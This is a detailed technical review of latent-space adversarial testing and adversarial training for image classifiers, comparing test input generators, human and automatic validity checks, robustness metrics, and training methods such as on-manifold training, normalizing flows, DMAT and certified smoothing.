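They compared five test input generators, programs that produce images that a classifier gets wrong. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad changes a latent code, and Feature Perturbations changes the outputs of a generator's first layers. DeepJanus redraws a digit by moving the control points of its outline. Each tool made 100 misclassified images from 5s in MNIST and 100 from 5s in SVHN. All except DeepJanus also made 20 from ImageNet's "pizza" class.

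Two people on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at each image and chose a class or an option such as "Not a handwritten digit". The study used 220 people in total and left out images on which the two disagreed about validity. In this table, "label kept" is a share of the valid images:

| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
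|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | not tested | not tested |

On MNIST, nearly all the images from the two generative tools looked like digits, but over 40% had become a different digit. Sinvad did far worse on SVHN. The two assessors agreed on 74 of its 100 misclassified images and judged 67 of these valid, but only about 6 still showed a 5 and could be confirmed as classifier errors.

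The latent search probably doesn't explain all of this loss. DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly, yet half of its valid SVHN images also lost their label. SVHN images are hard to read at this resolution and often include parts of neighbouring digits. Showing people unaltered SVHN images as well would have helped to separate the effect of the search from that of the dataset.

Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep its changes within the range of values seen in training. There are too few ImageNet results to settle this. People agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images, so its 60% is 6 images. In earlier work, Riccio and Tonella found that misclassified images are more likely to be invalid when the classifier is good. That makes sense, because the search has to move further to find an error. Uncorrected success rates may therefore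 become more misleading as classifiers improve.

### Later benchmarks

Maryam and colleagues ran one search method with three kinds of generative model, so that differences in the results would come from the models. An evolutionary search started from 100 codes per task and ran for up to 250 rounds, keeping each number in the code within the range seen in training. In total, 364 people judged the images, again two per image. The table gives the counts for the larger of two mutation sizes. Each cell lists the images that the classifier got wrong, then those that both assessors found valid, then those that also kept their label:

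| Task | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

The search fooled the classifier from at least 97% of the usable starting codes in every cell, so the raw success rate hardly distinguishes the methods. The number of confirmed errors, shown last in each cell, ranges from 4 to 63. With Stable Diffusion on SVHN, the search succeeded from all 95 usable codes but produced only 4 confirmed errors.

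These counts are probably too low, because an image is dropped if the two assessors disagree about its validity. Riccio and Tonella left such images out of the denominator as well, so the two studies' validity percentages are not comparable. The benchmark paper also reports that diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but its counts are 37 for diffusion and 5 for the GAN, a ratio of about 7.

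Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger mutations make images less likely to be valid or to keep their labels. With larger mutations, the share of valid images that kept their label fell in 8 of the 15 combinations of task and model and rose in the other 7. However, the share fell from 58% to 18% for diffusion on SVHN, so a tester can't assume that larger mutations are safe for a particular task.

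Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to improve validity by moving codes towards the average code w̄ before the search:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 the code does not change, and smaller values give more typical but less varied images. People checked what appear to be 25 misclassified images per setting, all generated with StyleGAN2. On MNIST, they accepted 11 images with ψ = 1 and 20 with ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10 the number rose from 13 to 17. The accepted MNIST images also became more alike, with the average LPIPS distance between them falling from 0.194 to 0.152. The improvement on MNIST is probably real, but the best value of ψ is uncertain with so few images. At ψ = 0.7 people accepted 14, fewer than at 0.6 or 0.8.

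Many evaluations still don't use human labels. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the most common measure of a test generator is the number of errors it finds with given resources. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools, including Sinvad and AdvGAN, by defect detection rate, attack success rate, LPIPS distance and perturbation size. None of these four measures can show whether an image's true class has changed, for example from a 3 to an 8.

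### Automatic validators and second classifiers

Automatic validators are meant to save people from checking every image. Riccio and Tonella tested two, SelfOracle and DAIV. DAIV comes from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021). Both train a VAE on the classifier's training data. The VAE reconstructs familiar images well and unusual ones badly, so the validator rejects any image whose reconstruction is poor enough.

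The validators agreed with people on 78% of the images overall, but they made mistakes in both directions:

- DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 MNIST digits from DeepXplore that people could read. Real MNIST digits have a plain black background, and these often did not.
- Both validators accepted every ImageNet image, including four from Sinvad that people agreed showed no real object. A VAE trained on such varied photographs can rebuild almost anything from familiar fragments.
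- Both accepted all of Sinvad's SVHN images, although most of the valid ones had lost their label. A convincing 1 is a typical house number, whatever digit it started as.

A likelihood measure can flag unusual images, but it can't confirm that an image shows the intended class. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a validator trained on a limited number of human labels, with active learning used to choose which images people should label. This method still requires some human work, but less of it, and the reported average accuracy is 97%.

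A researcher can use a second classifier to check a generated image's label, but it may make the same mistakes as the target. Networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same misleading cues, which is one reason attacks transfer between them. If an image still shows a 3 but both networks classify it as an 8, the researcher would conclude that the image had become an 8 and discard a real error. The second classifier can also be wrong when the target is right. If the image has become an 8 but the second classifier still labels it a 3, the researcher would count the target's correct label as an error.

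The problem gets worse if the judge's output is part of the attack's loss, as in the method of Song and colleagues, because the search can then succeed by fooling the judge. Most classifiers also have no "none" option, so they will label even a scribble as a digit. Upadhyay and Mukherjee guide their attack with a second classifier because they expect it to behave much like the target, but that similarity is undesirable in a judge. A judge with a different design and different training data should share fewer of the target's mistakes, though finding out how many requires human labels on at least a sample of the images.

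### Latent-space robustness metrics

In 2020, Buzhinsky and colleagues proposed a set of metrics that include some of these checks. Two of the metrics don't involve an attack. Latent generation accuracy is the share of images decoded from random codes that the classifier labels correctly, and latent reconstruction accuracy is the share of photographs it labels correctly after they have been encoded and decoded.

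A third metric, local latent noise accuracy, uses random changes to the code z of one photograph:

z′ = (z + ε · noise) / √(1 + ε²)

The code and the noise each have variance 1, so adding ε times the noise to the code gives a variance of 1 + ε², and dividing by √(1 + ε²) restores the variance to 1. Without this division, noisy codes would lie further from the origin than the codes the decoder trained on. The metric is the share of noisy versions that the classifier still labels correctly.

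The remaining metrics replace the noise with a gradient search. For each image, the search looks for the smallest latent change that causes an error. "Severity" is the average length of that change, and "adversarial accuracy" is the share of images for which it is longer than a chosen limit ρ. Both can start from random codes or from encoded photographs. For an ordinary classifier of CelebA faces by gender, with ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the results were:

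| Starting point | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 98.2% | 14.7% |
| Encoded photographs | 98.4% | 32.8% |

The classifier was right on 97.5% of the real photographs, so plain reconstruction caused hardly any errors. Random noise did not cause many either. In an example from Buzhinsky and colleagues, the classifier got an image's plain reconstruction wrong but still labelled 82.5% of the image's noisy versions correctly, even though noise with ε = 0.5 changes the code by over four times the limit set for the search. The search therefore caused most of the errors.

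About half of the smallest changes found for CelebA at ε = 0.5 left visible artefacts in the images, even though the altered codes were more probable under the prior than the originals. The formula first shrinks each code towards the origin, where the prior is highest, so a code can become more probable while its image gets worse. Checking only the codes' likelihood would therefore not have filtered out these images.

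### Why scores from different generators are not comparable

A latent-space score depends on both the classifier and the generator. If one decoder's codes were twice as large as another's for the same images, every latent distance would double even though the classifier hadn't changed. A shared prior prevents this rescaling, but decoders can still arrange the same images differently in latent space and stretch different directions.

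The starting images also make a large difference. For a noise-trained classifier of bedrooms and churches, Buzhinsky and colleagues measured an adversarial accuracy of 36.7% when the search started from encoded photographs and 5.2% when it started from random codes, using the same decoders and the same limit. The decoders produced worse images from random codes, which probably lowered the classifier's confidence before the search began.

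Maryam and colleagues tested the same classifier with different generators. With the smaller mutation size on MNIST, the search found errors from 4 of 99 starting codes with the VAE, 8 of 99 with the GAN and 44 of 87 with Stable Diffusion. They scaled the mutations to the range of values in each model's codes, but the codes differed in length. The VAE's had 400 numbers, the GAN's 100 and Stable Diffusion's 16,384. If the share of starting codes that led to no errors were used as a robustness score, the same classifier would score 96% with the VAE, 92% with the GAN and 49% with Stable Diffusion.

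The choice of units can also mislead. Buzhinsky and colleagues divide the L2 norm by the square root of the code's length and set the limit ρ at 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CelebA. Because the MNIST codes have 64 numbers and the CelebA codes have 511, the ordinary Euclidean limits are nearly equal, at 2.4 and about 2.3.

A fair comparison of two classifiers therefore needs the same generator, starting images and latent budget for both. Repeating the comparison with a second generator would test whether the ranking depends on the choice of generator.

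### When an unrealistic image still matters

Most of these checks help predict how a classifier will behave on real images, but an attacker has a different aim. If a system accepts uploaded files, an attacker can submit any image, whether or not it lies on the data manifold. An artefact that fools the classifier, or a plain reconstruction that it already gets wrong, is as useful to the attacker as a natural-looking change. Riccio and Tonella similarly call pixel-changing tools more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because such perturbations rarely arise in ordinary use.

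Which standard of validity to apply depends on the question:

| Standard | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| People still give the image its intended label | Did the classifier make a mistake on this image? |
| The image also resembles real data and has no artefacts | Is the classifier likely to make such mistakes in ordinary use? |
| The classifier was right before the change, and random changes of equal size cause fewer errors | Did the search cause the mistake? |
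| An attacker can submit the image and gain from the result | Can someone exploit the system? |

In *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*, Schneider and Apruzzese (2022) describe a case that meets the last standard but may fail the first. A clothing seller alters product photographs so that a search engine mistakes the brand for a more expensive one, and the alterations are visible because the seller also wants to impress buyers. They argue that people are less likely to suspect an attack when the misclassified picture looks somewhat confusing than when it looks ordinary. Their method mixes the image's code with that of a real example of the target class, so if the limit is loose enough, the altered shirt may look like the expensive brand. The classifier would then be right about the picture, but the search engine would still list the shirt under the wrong brand.

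## Does training on latent-space attacks improve accuracy or robustness?

Training on latent-space attacks can raise accuracy on ordinary images, most clearly when labelled data are scarce and the decoder is faithful. It also makes a classifier more robust to further latent attacks, but gives almost no protection against pixel attacks unless the training includes those too. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and none used a diffusion model.

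### One training step

Stutz and colleagues proposed on-manifold adversarial training, which has the same two levels as ordinary adversarial training but searches over codes:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [the maximum of ℒ(f(dec(enc(x) + ζ); w), y) over all ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η]

The search changes the generative model's code and leaves the classifier's hidden activations alone. With one VAE-GAN per class, a training step runs as follows:

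1. Take a batch of labelled images and leave half of them clean.
2. Encode each of the others with the encoder for its class.
3. Start from a random ζ within the budget and take 40 gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss, keeping its weights w fixed.
4. Decode z + ζ and give the new image the original label y.
5. Update w once to lower the loss on the clean and decoded images together.

The VAE-GANs stay fixed during this training. The search always runs for all 40 rounds, whereas the attack used for testing stops at the first error. Each weight update therefore needs about 40 extra passes through the decoder and the classifier.

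Step 4 makes preserving the label more important than it is in an attack. If a latent change turns a 3 into an 8, an attacker counts a false success, but training on that image with its original label trains the classifier to call an 8 a 3.

### How the gain depends on the decoder

Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared their test error with that of ordinary training. They published the results as curves, which show the following pattern:

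| Dataset | Decoder | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FONTS | The true one | Clear gain, largest with few training images |
| FONTS | Learned VAE-GANs | The gain remains |
| EMNIST | Learned VAE-GANs | Smaller gain |
| Fashion-MNIST | Learned VAE-GANs | Little gain |
| CelebA | Learned VAE-GANs | Little gain |

The gain shrinks as the images become harder to model, which fits their explanation that the benefit depends on how realistic the decoded images are. Their results from replacing the class-specific VAE-GANs with a single one for all classes also support this explanation. Accuracy on FONTS and EMNIST fell slightly below that of ordinary training because too many decoded images had crossed into another class.

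The search also matters, because training on images decoded from random latent changes did not help. Stopping the search at the first error, or training only on adversarial images, made little difference to accuracy.

The gains with few training images would probably be smaller if those were the only labelled images available. Yüksel and colleagues, who replicated the set-up on Fashion-MNIST, trained the generative models on the full dataset even when the classifier received only part of it. Because a class-specific VAE-GAN learns from images already sorted by label, a classifier trained on a few hundred images benefits indirectly from the labels of tens of thousands more. Someone with only a few hundred labelled images could not train such good VAE-GANs.

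### Known transformations instead of a decoder

If the harmless variations in a dataset are already known, the decoder is unnecessary. Adversarial transformation training replaces it with a function T(x; t) that shifts, shears, scales and rotates the image according to six numbers t. The inner search is for the values of t, within a limit, that raise the loss most.

On FONTS, training on adversarial transformations is the same as on-manifold training with the true decoder, because these transformations generated the data. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it recovered the gain that the VAE-GANs had partly or wholly lost, and it did better than applying the same transformations at random. It changes the real training image directly, so there is no reconstruction error. However, a person must choose the transformations and limit them, since rotating a 6 far enough makes it a 9. Six transformation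 parameters also can't describe all the ways pullovers differ.

### The effect on regular robustness

On-manifold training left the success rate of regular pixel attacks unchanged. Ordinary adversarial training reduced that rate but lowered accuracy on FONTS, where it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the attacks being off-manifold, which means the network has to learn to ignore noise patterns that never occur in the data, in addition to learning the task.

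They also combined the two kinds of training. The combination gave higher accuracy but lower regular robustness than ordinary adversarial training alone, so a developer can use it to choose a balance between the two.

### Exact decoding with a normalizing flow

Yüksel and colleagues suspected that VAE-GANs fail on harder datasets because they reconstruct images inexactly. If decoding an unchanged code already alters the image, a very small change to the code does not guarantee a very small change to the image. They used a normalizing flow instead, which can reverse its encoding exactly.

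The main kind of layer in a flow, an affine coupling layer, splits its input x into two parts, a and b. It copies a and uses it to rescale and shift b:

a′ = a
b′ = b · exp(s(a)) + t(a)

The functions s and t are ordinary neural networks. To reverse the layer, one reads a from a′, computes s(a) and t(a) again, and solves for b:

b = (b′ − t(a)) · exp(−s(a))

If the input is (2, 3) and the networks return s = ln 2 and t = 1 for a = 2, the output is (2, 7), because 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. To recover the 3 from the output, we compute (7 − 1)/2. This doesn't require inverting s or t, so they can be arbitrarily complicated.

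One layer leaves half the numbers untouched, so the flow mixes the numbers between layers and different ones change each time. The flow used for colour images, called Glow, has 96 such steps. Training maximises the likelihood of the data:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The second term corrects for how much the encoding stretches or shrinks the space around x. For a coupling layer, it is the sum of the values in s(a), so it is quick to compute.

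Yüksel and colleagues trained classifiers on two kinds of latent change. The random attack adds Gaussian noise to the code, multiplied by 0.25 and clipped so that no number changes by more than 0.25. The adversarial attack takes three steps of length 0.5 up the gradient g of the classifier's loss with respect to ζ,

ζ ← Π(ζ + 0.5 · g/‖g‖₂)

where Π shortens ζ whenever its L2 norm exceeds 1.

A flow's code has as many numbers as the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so random noise of this kind has a typical length of about 10. The adversarial changes had a length of at most 1, but they changed the pixels slightly more on average than the noise did (an L2 norm of 4.6, compared with 4.2). The search evidently finds directions in which a small change to the code produces a large change in the image.

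### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The classifier was a ResNet-18, trained on either 2,500 of the CIFAR-10 training images (5%) or all of them. The "common augmentation" in the table is random crops and mirror images. Cutout masks a square of the image, and mixup blends two images along with their labels.

| Training method | 5% of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no augmentation | 49.8% | 89.7% |
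| Standard with common augmentation | 64.1% | 95.2% |
| VAE-GAN, on-manifold training | 58.9% | 94.2% |
| Cutout | 66.8% | 96.0% |
| Mixup | 73.4% | 95.9% |
| Flow, random latent attack | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Flow, adversarial latent attack | 80.4% | 96.6% |

With 5% of the data, the adversarial latent attack beat mixup by 7 percentage points in accuracy and common augmentation by 16.3. With all the data, it beat cutout by 0.6 points, or about 60 of the 10,000 test images. Pixel-space adversarial training lowers accuracy instead. In the same study, it reached only 86.3% with PGD changes of up to 0.03 per pixel.

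The random attack accounts for 6.0 of the 16.3 points gained over common augmentation with little data, and 1.1 of the 1.4 points gained with the full dataset. Searching for hard examples therefore matters a good deal when data are scarce and much less otherwise. On Fashion-MNIST, random latent changes gave no clear gain, as Stutz and colleagues also found. Adversarial changes helped at every training-set size from 600 to 50,000, although the gain shrank as the data grew.

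The earlier caveat may also apply to the 5% figures. The paper describes only the classifier as restricted to 2,500 images, so the flow model, Glow, probably trained on many more. Glow needs no labels, so the extra images are less of an advantage than they would be with a class-specific VAE-GAN. Still, the standard, cutout and mixup classifiers had no access to unlabelled images.

### Did VAE-GAN training lower accuracy?

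Yüksel and colleagues say that VAE-GAN training lowers test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but in the table above it does so only relative to common augmentation. The VAE-GAN accuracies, 58.9% and 94.2%, are well above those for standard training without augmentation.

The fair baseline depends on whether the VAE-GAN's classifier also trained with crops and mirror images. The paper explicitly states only that the VAE-GAN itself did not. When a second experiment removed augmentation everywhere, the VAE-GAN method reached only 49.4% with 5% of the data, 9.5 points below its result in the main table. This gap suggests that the classifier in the main table did use augmentation. If so, common augmentation is the right baseline, and the VAE-GAN images lowered accuracy by 5.2 points with 5% of the data and by 1.0 point with all of it.

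Without augmentation, the VAE-GAN scored 49.4% and standard training 49.8%, a difference too small to count as harm. The flow's adversarial attack reached 58.2%. The damage with augmentation may have arisen because the VAE-GANs were never trained on cropped or mirrored images and so reconstructed them badly. The paper gives no VAE-GAN result for CIFAR-100.

The VAE-GANs also used settings that Stutz and colleagues made for CelebA, the only colour dataset in their source code. These include a latent code of 25 numbers and 30 passes through the training data. CelebA faces resemble one another much more than the dogs or ships in CIFAR-10 do, so 25 numbers may be too few for CIFAR-10.

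The experiment therefore shows that one untuned VAE-GAN design works poorly on CIFAR-10, but not that inexact reconstruction is the cause. The flow differed from the VAE-GAN in several other ways, including its size, its much longer code and its training on augmented images. Yüksel and colleagues partly acknowledge this by leaving it to future work to separate the effect of exact coding from that of other modelling improvements.

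### Are the flow's images on the manifold?

Because a flow's code is as long as the image, the latent attacks that the paper describes as searches over the data manifold are not confined to a low-dimensional manifold. The decoder's Jacobian is square and invertible, so it has no normal space, and every possible image has a code, including static and regular adversarial examples. A flow does give a measure of which images are probable, and a latent budget follows this measure more closely than a pixel budget does.

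The attacked images appear to remain typical. Their Fréchet distance from the CIFAR-10 training images was 3.65, compared with 23.61 for PGD images, although the latent attack changed the pixels about four times as much as PGD did in the L2 norm.

The transfer experiments are harder to reconcile with the manifold account. Yüksel and colleagues trained a classifier on 5% of SVHN, the house-number dataset, using flows trained on two different datasets:

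| Flow trained on | Random latent attack | Adversarial latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| No flow (standard training) | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| SVHN | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 90.5% |

A flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles improved the house-number classifier more than a flow trained on house numbers did. The first flow may have learned general variations in colour, lighting and texture, since it probably didn't model the manifold of house numbers better. The method would then be a form of learned data augmentation. Using a CIFAR-10 flow for the adversarial attack also raised CIFAR-100 accuracy with 10% of the data from 36.4% to 45.0%. One pretrained flow can therefore serve several tasks, which is useful in practice.

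### Training on unlabelled images

Every method so far needs a label to compute the loss that the attack raises. *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (2020) removes this requirement, building on an earlier pixel-space method. Virtual adversarial training looks for the small change that most alters the classifier's own predicted probabilities, then trains the classifier to reduce that difference. The latent version makes the change in the code of a VAE or of Glow:

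maximise KL(f(x) ‖ f(dec(enc(x) + ζ))) over ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ η

In semi-supervised learning, where most images have no label, the ordinary loss applies only to the labelled images, while this extra term can apply to all of them. The term penalizes only inconsistent predictions, so if the classifier is wrong about an unlabelled image, training spreads the same wrong answer to its neighbours. The method therefore still depends on the labelled images to get most predictions right.

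### Robustness to one attack does not carry over to another

A classifier can be more accurate without being more robust. Yüksel and colleagues ran their adversarial latent attack on four CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained differently. Accuracy under attack was 58.8% after standard training, 71.2% after random latent training and 76.4% after adversarial latent training. After pixel-space adversarial training it was 36.2%, lower than after standard training. The researchers did not test the latent-trained classifiers against pixel attacks.

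Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested both directions on a dataset they built, OM-ImageNet. They trained StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. For each photograph, they searched for the StyleGAN code that produced the closest image, and used that image in place of the photograph. StyleGAN can therefore reproduce every image in OM-ImageNet exactly from a known code w, so reconstruction error doesn't affect the comparison.

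Their method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT), adds the two kinds of adversarial loss together:

minimise over the classifier's weights the sum over images of [max over δ of ℒ(f(g(w + 0) + δ), y) + max over ζ of ℒ(f(g(w + ζ)), y)]

Here g is StyleGAN's decoder. In training, δ could change each pixel by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, and ζ could change each number in the code by up to 0.02. Each was found with five gradient steps. The classifier was a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy on all test images. The first two attacks took 50 steps. No classifier was trained on the last two.

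| Trained on | No attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD | Fog attack | L2 pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 11.1% | 2.3% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Both (DMAT) | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 51.4% |

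Training on latent-space attacks alone raised accuracy by up to 6 points but left the classifier with no robustness to pixel PGD. Training on the weaker, one-step attack improved accuracy more than training on the stronger attack, but produced less robustness to latent-space attacks.

DMAT kept most of each benefit. It was 4.7 points more accurate than pixel training on unattacked images and only 1.0 point less accurate under pixel PGD. The 1.0-point gap slightly understates the loss of robustness, because DMAT started from a higher accuracy. Among images the classifier had labelled correctly, pixel PGD succeeded on about 51% with DMAT and 47% with pixel training. DMAT therefore gained accuracy with a modest loss of robustness, the same trade-off that Stutz and colleagues found.

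The results on unfamiliar attacks are the best argument for combining pixel and latent training. DMAT beat pixel training on all seven such attacks that Lin and colleagues tried, by 12 points for adversarial fog and about 1 point for Gabor noise, a pattern of stripes. Fog changes an image broadly, much as a latent change does. The gain of more than 9 points against L2 pixel attacks is more surprising, since pixel training should already cover such changes.

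Lin and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on the original photographs, which StyleGAN cannot reproduce exactly. DMAT remained more accurate than pixel training on unattacked photographs (74.7% against 71.1%) and under fog (36.3% against 23.3%), but less accurate under pixel PGD (34.6% against 37.3%). The L1 figures for the adversarially trained classifiers are the same for the original photographs as for the projected images, so one of the two columns was probably copied by mistake.

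All these classifiers were trained on StyleGAN's versions of the photographs. The study didn't train one on the originals, so it doesn't show whether someone who already has the photographs would gain by projecting them first.

### Searching for pairs of codes

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, used a latent search for a different purpose, to resist small pixel changes. They started from DefenseGAN, which tries to remove adversarial noise by replacing each image with the nearest one that a GAN can generate and classifying that instead. An earlier attack had reduced DefenseGAN's accuracy on MNIST from a claimed 96% to 55%. Jalal and colleagues reduced it to 3%, with the same limit on pixel changes, by searching for latent codes whose images were close to the original digit but still misclassified after DefenseGAN had processed them.

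They then built a related search into training. It looks for two codes, z and z′, that generate similar images to which the classifier responds differently:

minimise over w: μ · [max over z, z′ of ℒ(f(G(z)), f(G(z′)))] + (1 − μ) · [average of ℒ(f(x), y)]

subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2d + 2ε

The weight μ balances consistency on generated pairs against ordinary accuracy. ε is the largest pixel perturbation to defend against, and d is the largest distance from a real image to the nearest generated one. The limit follows from the triangle inequality. A real image x lies within d of some generated image G(z). An attacked image x′ lies within ε of x, so it is at most d + ε from G(z). The generated image nearest to x′ is therefore also within d + ε of x′, so the two generated images are at most 2d + 2ε apart.

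This search needs neither a real starting image nor a label, and it explores far fewer dimensions than a search over pixels. Unlike on-manifold training, it limits the distance between the decoded images rather than between their codes.

Jalal and colleagues argue that a classifier that is consistent on all such pairs is also safe near real images. This holds for a system that classifies the nearest generated image, as DefenseGAN does, but not for a classifier that receives x′ directly, because it may respond to noise in x′ that neither generated image contains. Lin and colleagues' latent-trained classifiers have near-zero pixel robustness, which suggests that the argument does fail for such classifiers.

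Jalal and colleagues alternated their method with ordinary adversarial training. In the 2019 revision of the paper, the combination was 96.26% accurate on MNIST under white-box attacks with an L2 norm of up to 1.5. The best earlier method, TRADES, was 91.88% accurate. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. The test used real digits, so the result is comparable with others from the time, but MNIST is the easiest of the datasets here to model with a GAN.

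### Learning a set of real changes

The methods above take whatever variation the generative model happened to learn. Wong and Kolter instead learn a set of allowed images for one chosen kind of change. Their generator is the decoder of a conditional VAE, which has three networks:

- The prior network receives only the original image x and returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the code.
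- The encoder, used only in training, receives both x and an altered version of it.
- The decoder g receives x and a code, and returns an altered image.

Training pulls the encoder's codes towards the range that the prior network predicts, so that afterwards the prior network and decoder suffice. For a new image, the prior network sets the centre and scale of the ball of codes, so the allowed set is

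S(x) = {g(μ(x) + σ(x) · u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ η}

The decoder receives the original image, so it only has to model the change, which avoids most of a VAE's usual blur. Wong and Kolter prove that if training makes the model's loss low enough, the set contains a close approximation of each real altered image, which matters for defence, and random codes tend to produce such images, which matters for data augmentation.

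The CIFAR-10 experiment used 12 corruptions at the highest severity, including fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. Half of the corrupted images' codes fall within a distance of 3.9 and three-quarters within 10.2, and the table uses these distances as budgets.

| Training method | Clean images | The 12 corruptions | Three new corruptions | Attack, η = 3.9 | Attack, η = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
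| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the VAE | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial images from the VAE | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| L∞ pixel attacks (pretrained network) | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

At η = 3.9, adversarial training beat training on the corrupted images by about 29 percentage points, according to Wong and Kolter's table. Their text gives 17.8% for the corrupted-image method instead of the table's 37.2%, which would make the lead much larger.

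The attacks in the last two columns use the same VAE that supplied the training images, which favors the two VAE methods. The middle columns are better evidence because they use real corruptions. On those, both VAE methods beat direct training on the corrupted images by 3 to 5 points, and they lost less than 1 point on clean images. Random and adversarial codes did equally well. As with the flow on the full CIFAR-10 training set, most of the improvement in ordinary accuracy came from the generative model, and the search mainly helped against a strong attacker.

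Compared with training directly on differently lit photographs, training on adversarial images from the VAE lowered accuracy but improved robustness to the strongest lighting attack. The task was to label each pixel of an indoor scene by material, using a dataset with 25 lighting conditions per scene. Direct training gave 45.2% accuracy, compared with 41.5% for random images from the VAE and 41.7% for adversarial images found by searching its latent space. Under the strongest attack, adversarial training gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for direct training and 24.7% for random images from the VAE.

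### What the certificates cover

Wong and Kolter also certified their classifiers, using randomized smoothing. The method adds Gaussian noise to the code many times, classifies each generated image and takes the most common answer. If that answer's true share of the votes is at least p, with p above one half, no change to the code shorter than

σ_noise · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ_noise = 1.22 and p = 0.9, for example, the certified radius is 1.22 × 1.28, or about 1.56. The share p comes from 10,000 samples, so each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

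With that noise level, the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier was correct and certified on 66.1% of test images at η = 2.7 and 15.3% at η = 3.9. Raising the noise to 3.19 increased certified accuracy at η = 3.9 to 39.4% but reduced clean accuracy from 94.0% to 86.7%. The table also lists 86.7% at η = 2.7 for the higher noise level, which looks like a mistake because it equals the clean accuracy. No classifier had any certified accuracy at η = 10.2, although the adversarially trained one kept 55.6% accuracy under attack at that budget. In the lighting task, 12.4% of pixels were certified at the median code distance.

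The smaller budgets still cover recognisable changes, because different corruptions lie at different distances in the latent space. A radius of 3.9 covers most defocus blur and JPEG compression. Fog, frost and snow lie beyond a radius of 5, so these certificates do not cover them. Even within the radius, the guarantee applies only to the blurred images that the VAE can produce.

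## How is perturbing a network's hidden activations different?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden activations of the network being trained and uses no generative model. It is easy to confuse with on-manifold adversarial training because "latent" here refers to those activations. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, covers LAT and attacks on disentangled latent codes under a single heading. But unlike a changed latent code, which decodes to an image, a changed hidden activation only changes the network's output.

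### Splitting the network in two

To describe LAT, we cut the classifier at one layer. The part before the cut, h, turns an image x into hidden activations h(x). The part after it, g, turns those into class probabilities, so f(x) = g(h(x)). LAT adds a perturbation δ at the cut:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [the maximum of ℒ(g(h(x) + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

This is ordinary adversarial training, except that it perturbs the hidden activations h(x) instead of the image x. It still uses PGD for the inner maximization. The method uses no decoder and never changes the image.

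The perturbed activations may not match any possible image. Consider a classifier for images with a single pixel x, between 0 and 1, that has to tell bright (above 0.5) from dark. Let h return two numbers,

a = max(x − 0.5, 0) and b = max(0.5 − x, 0)

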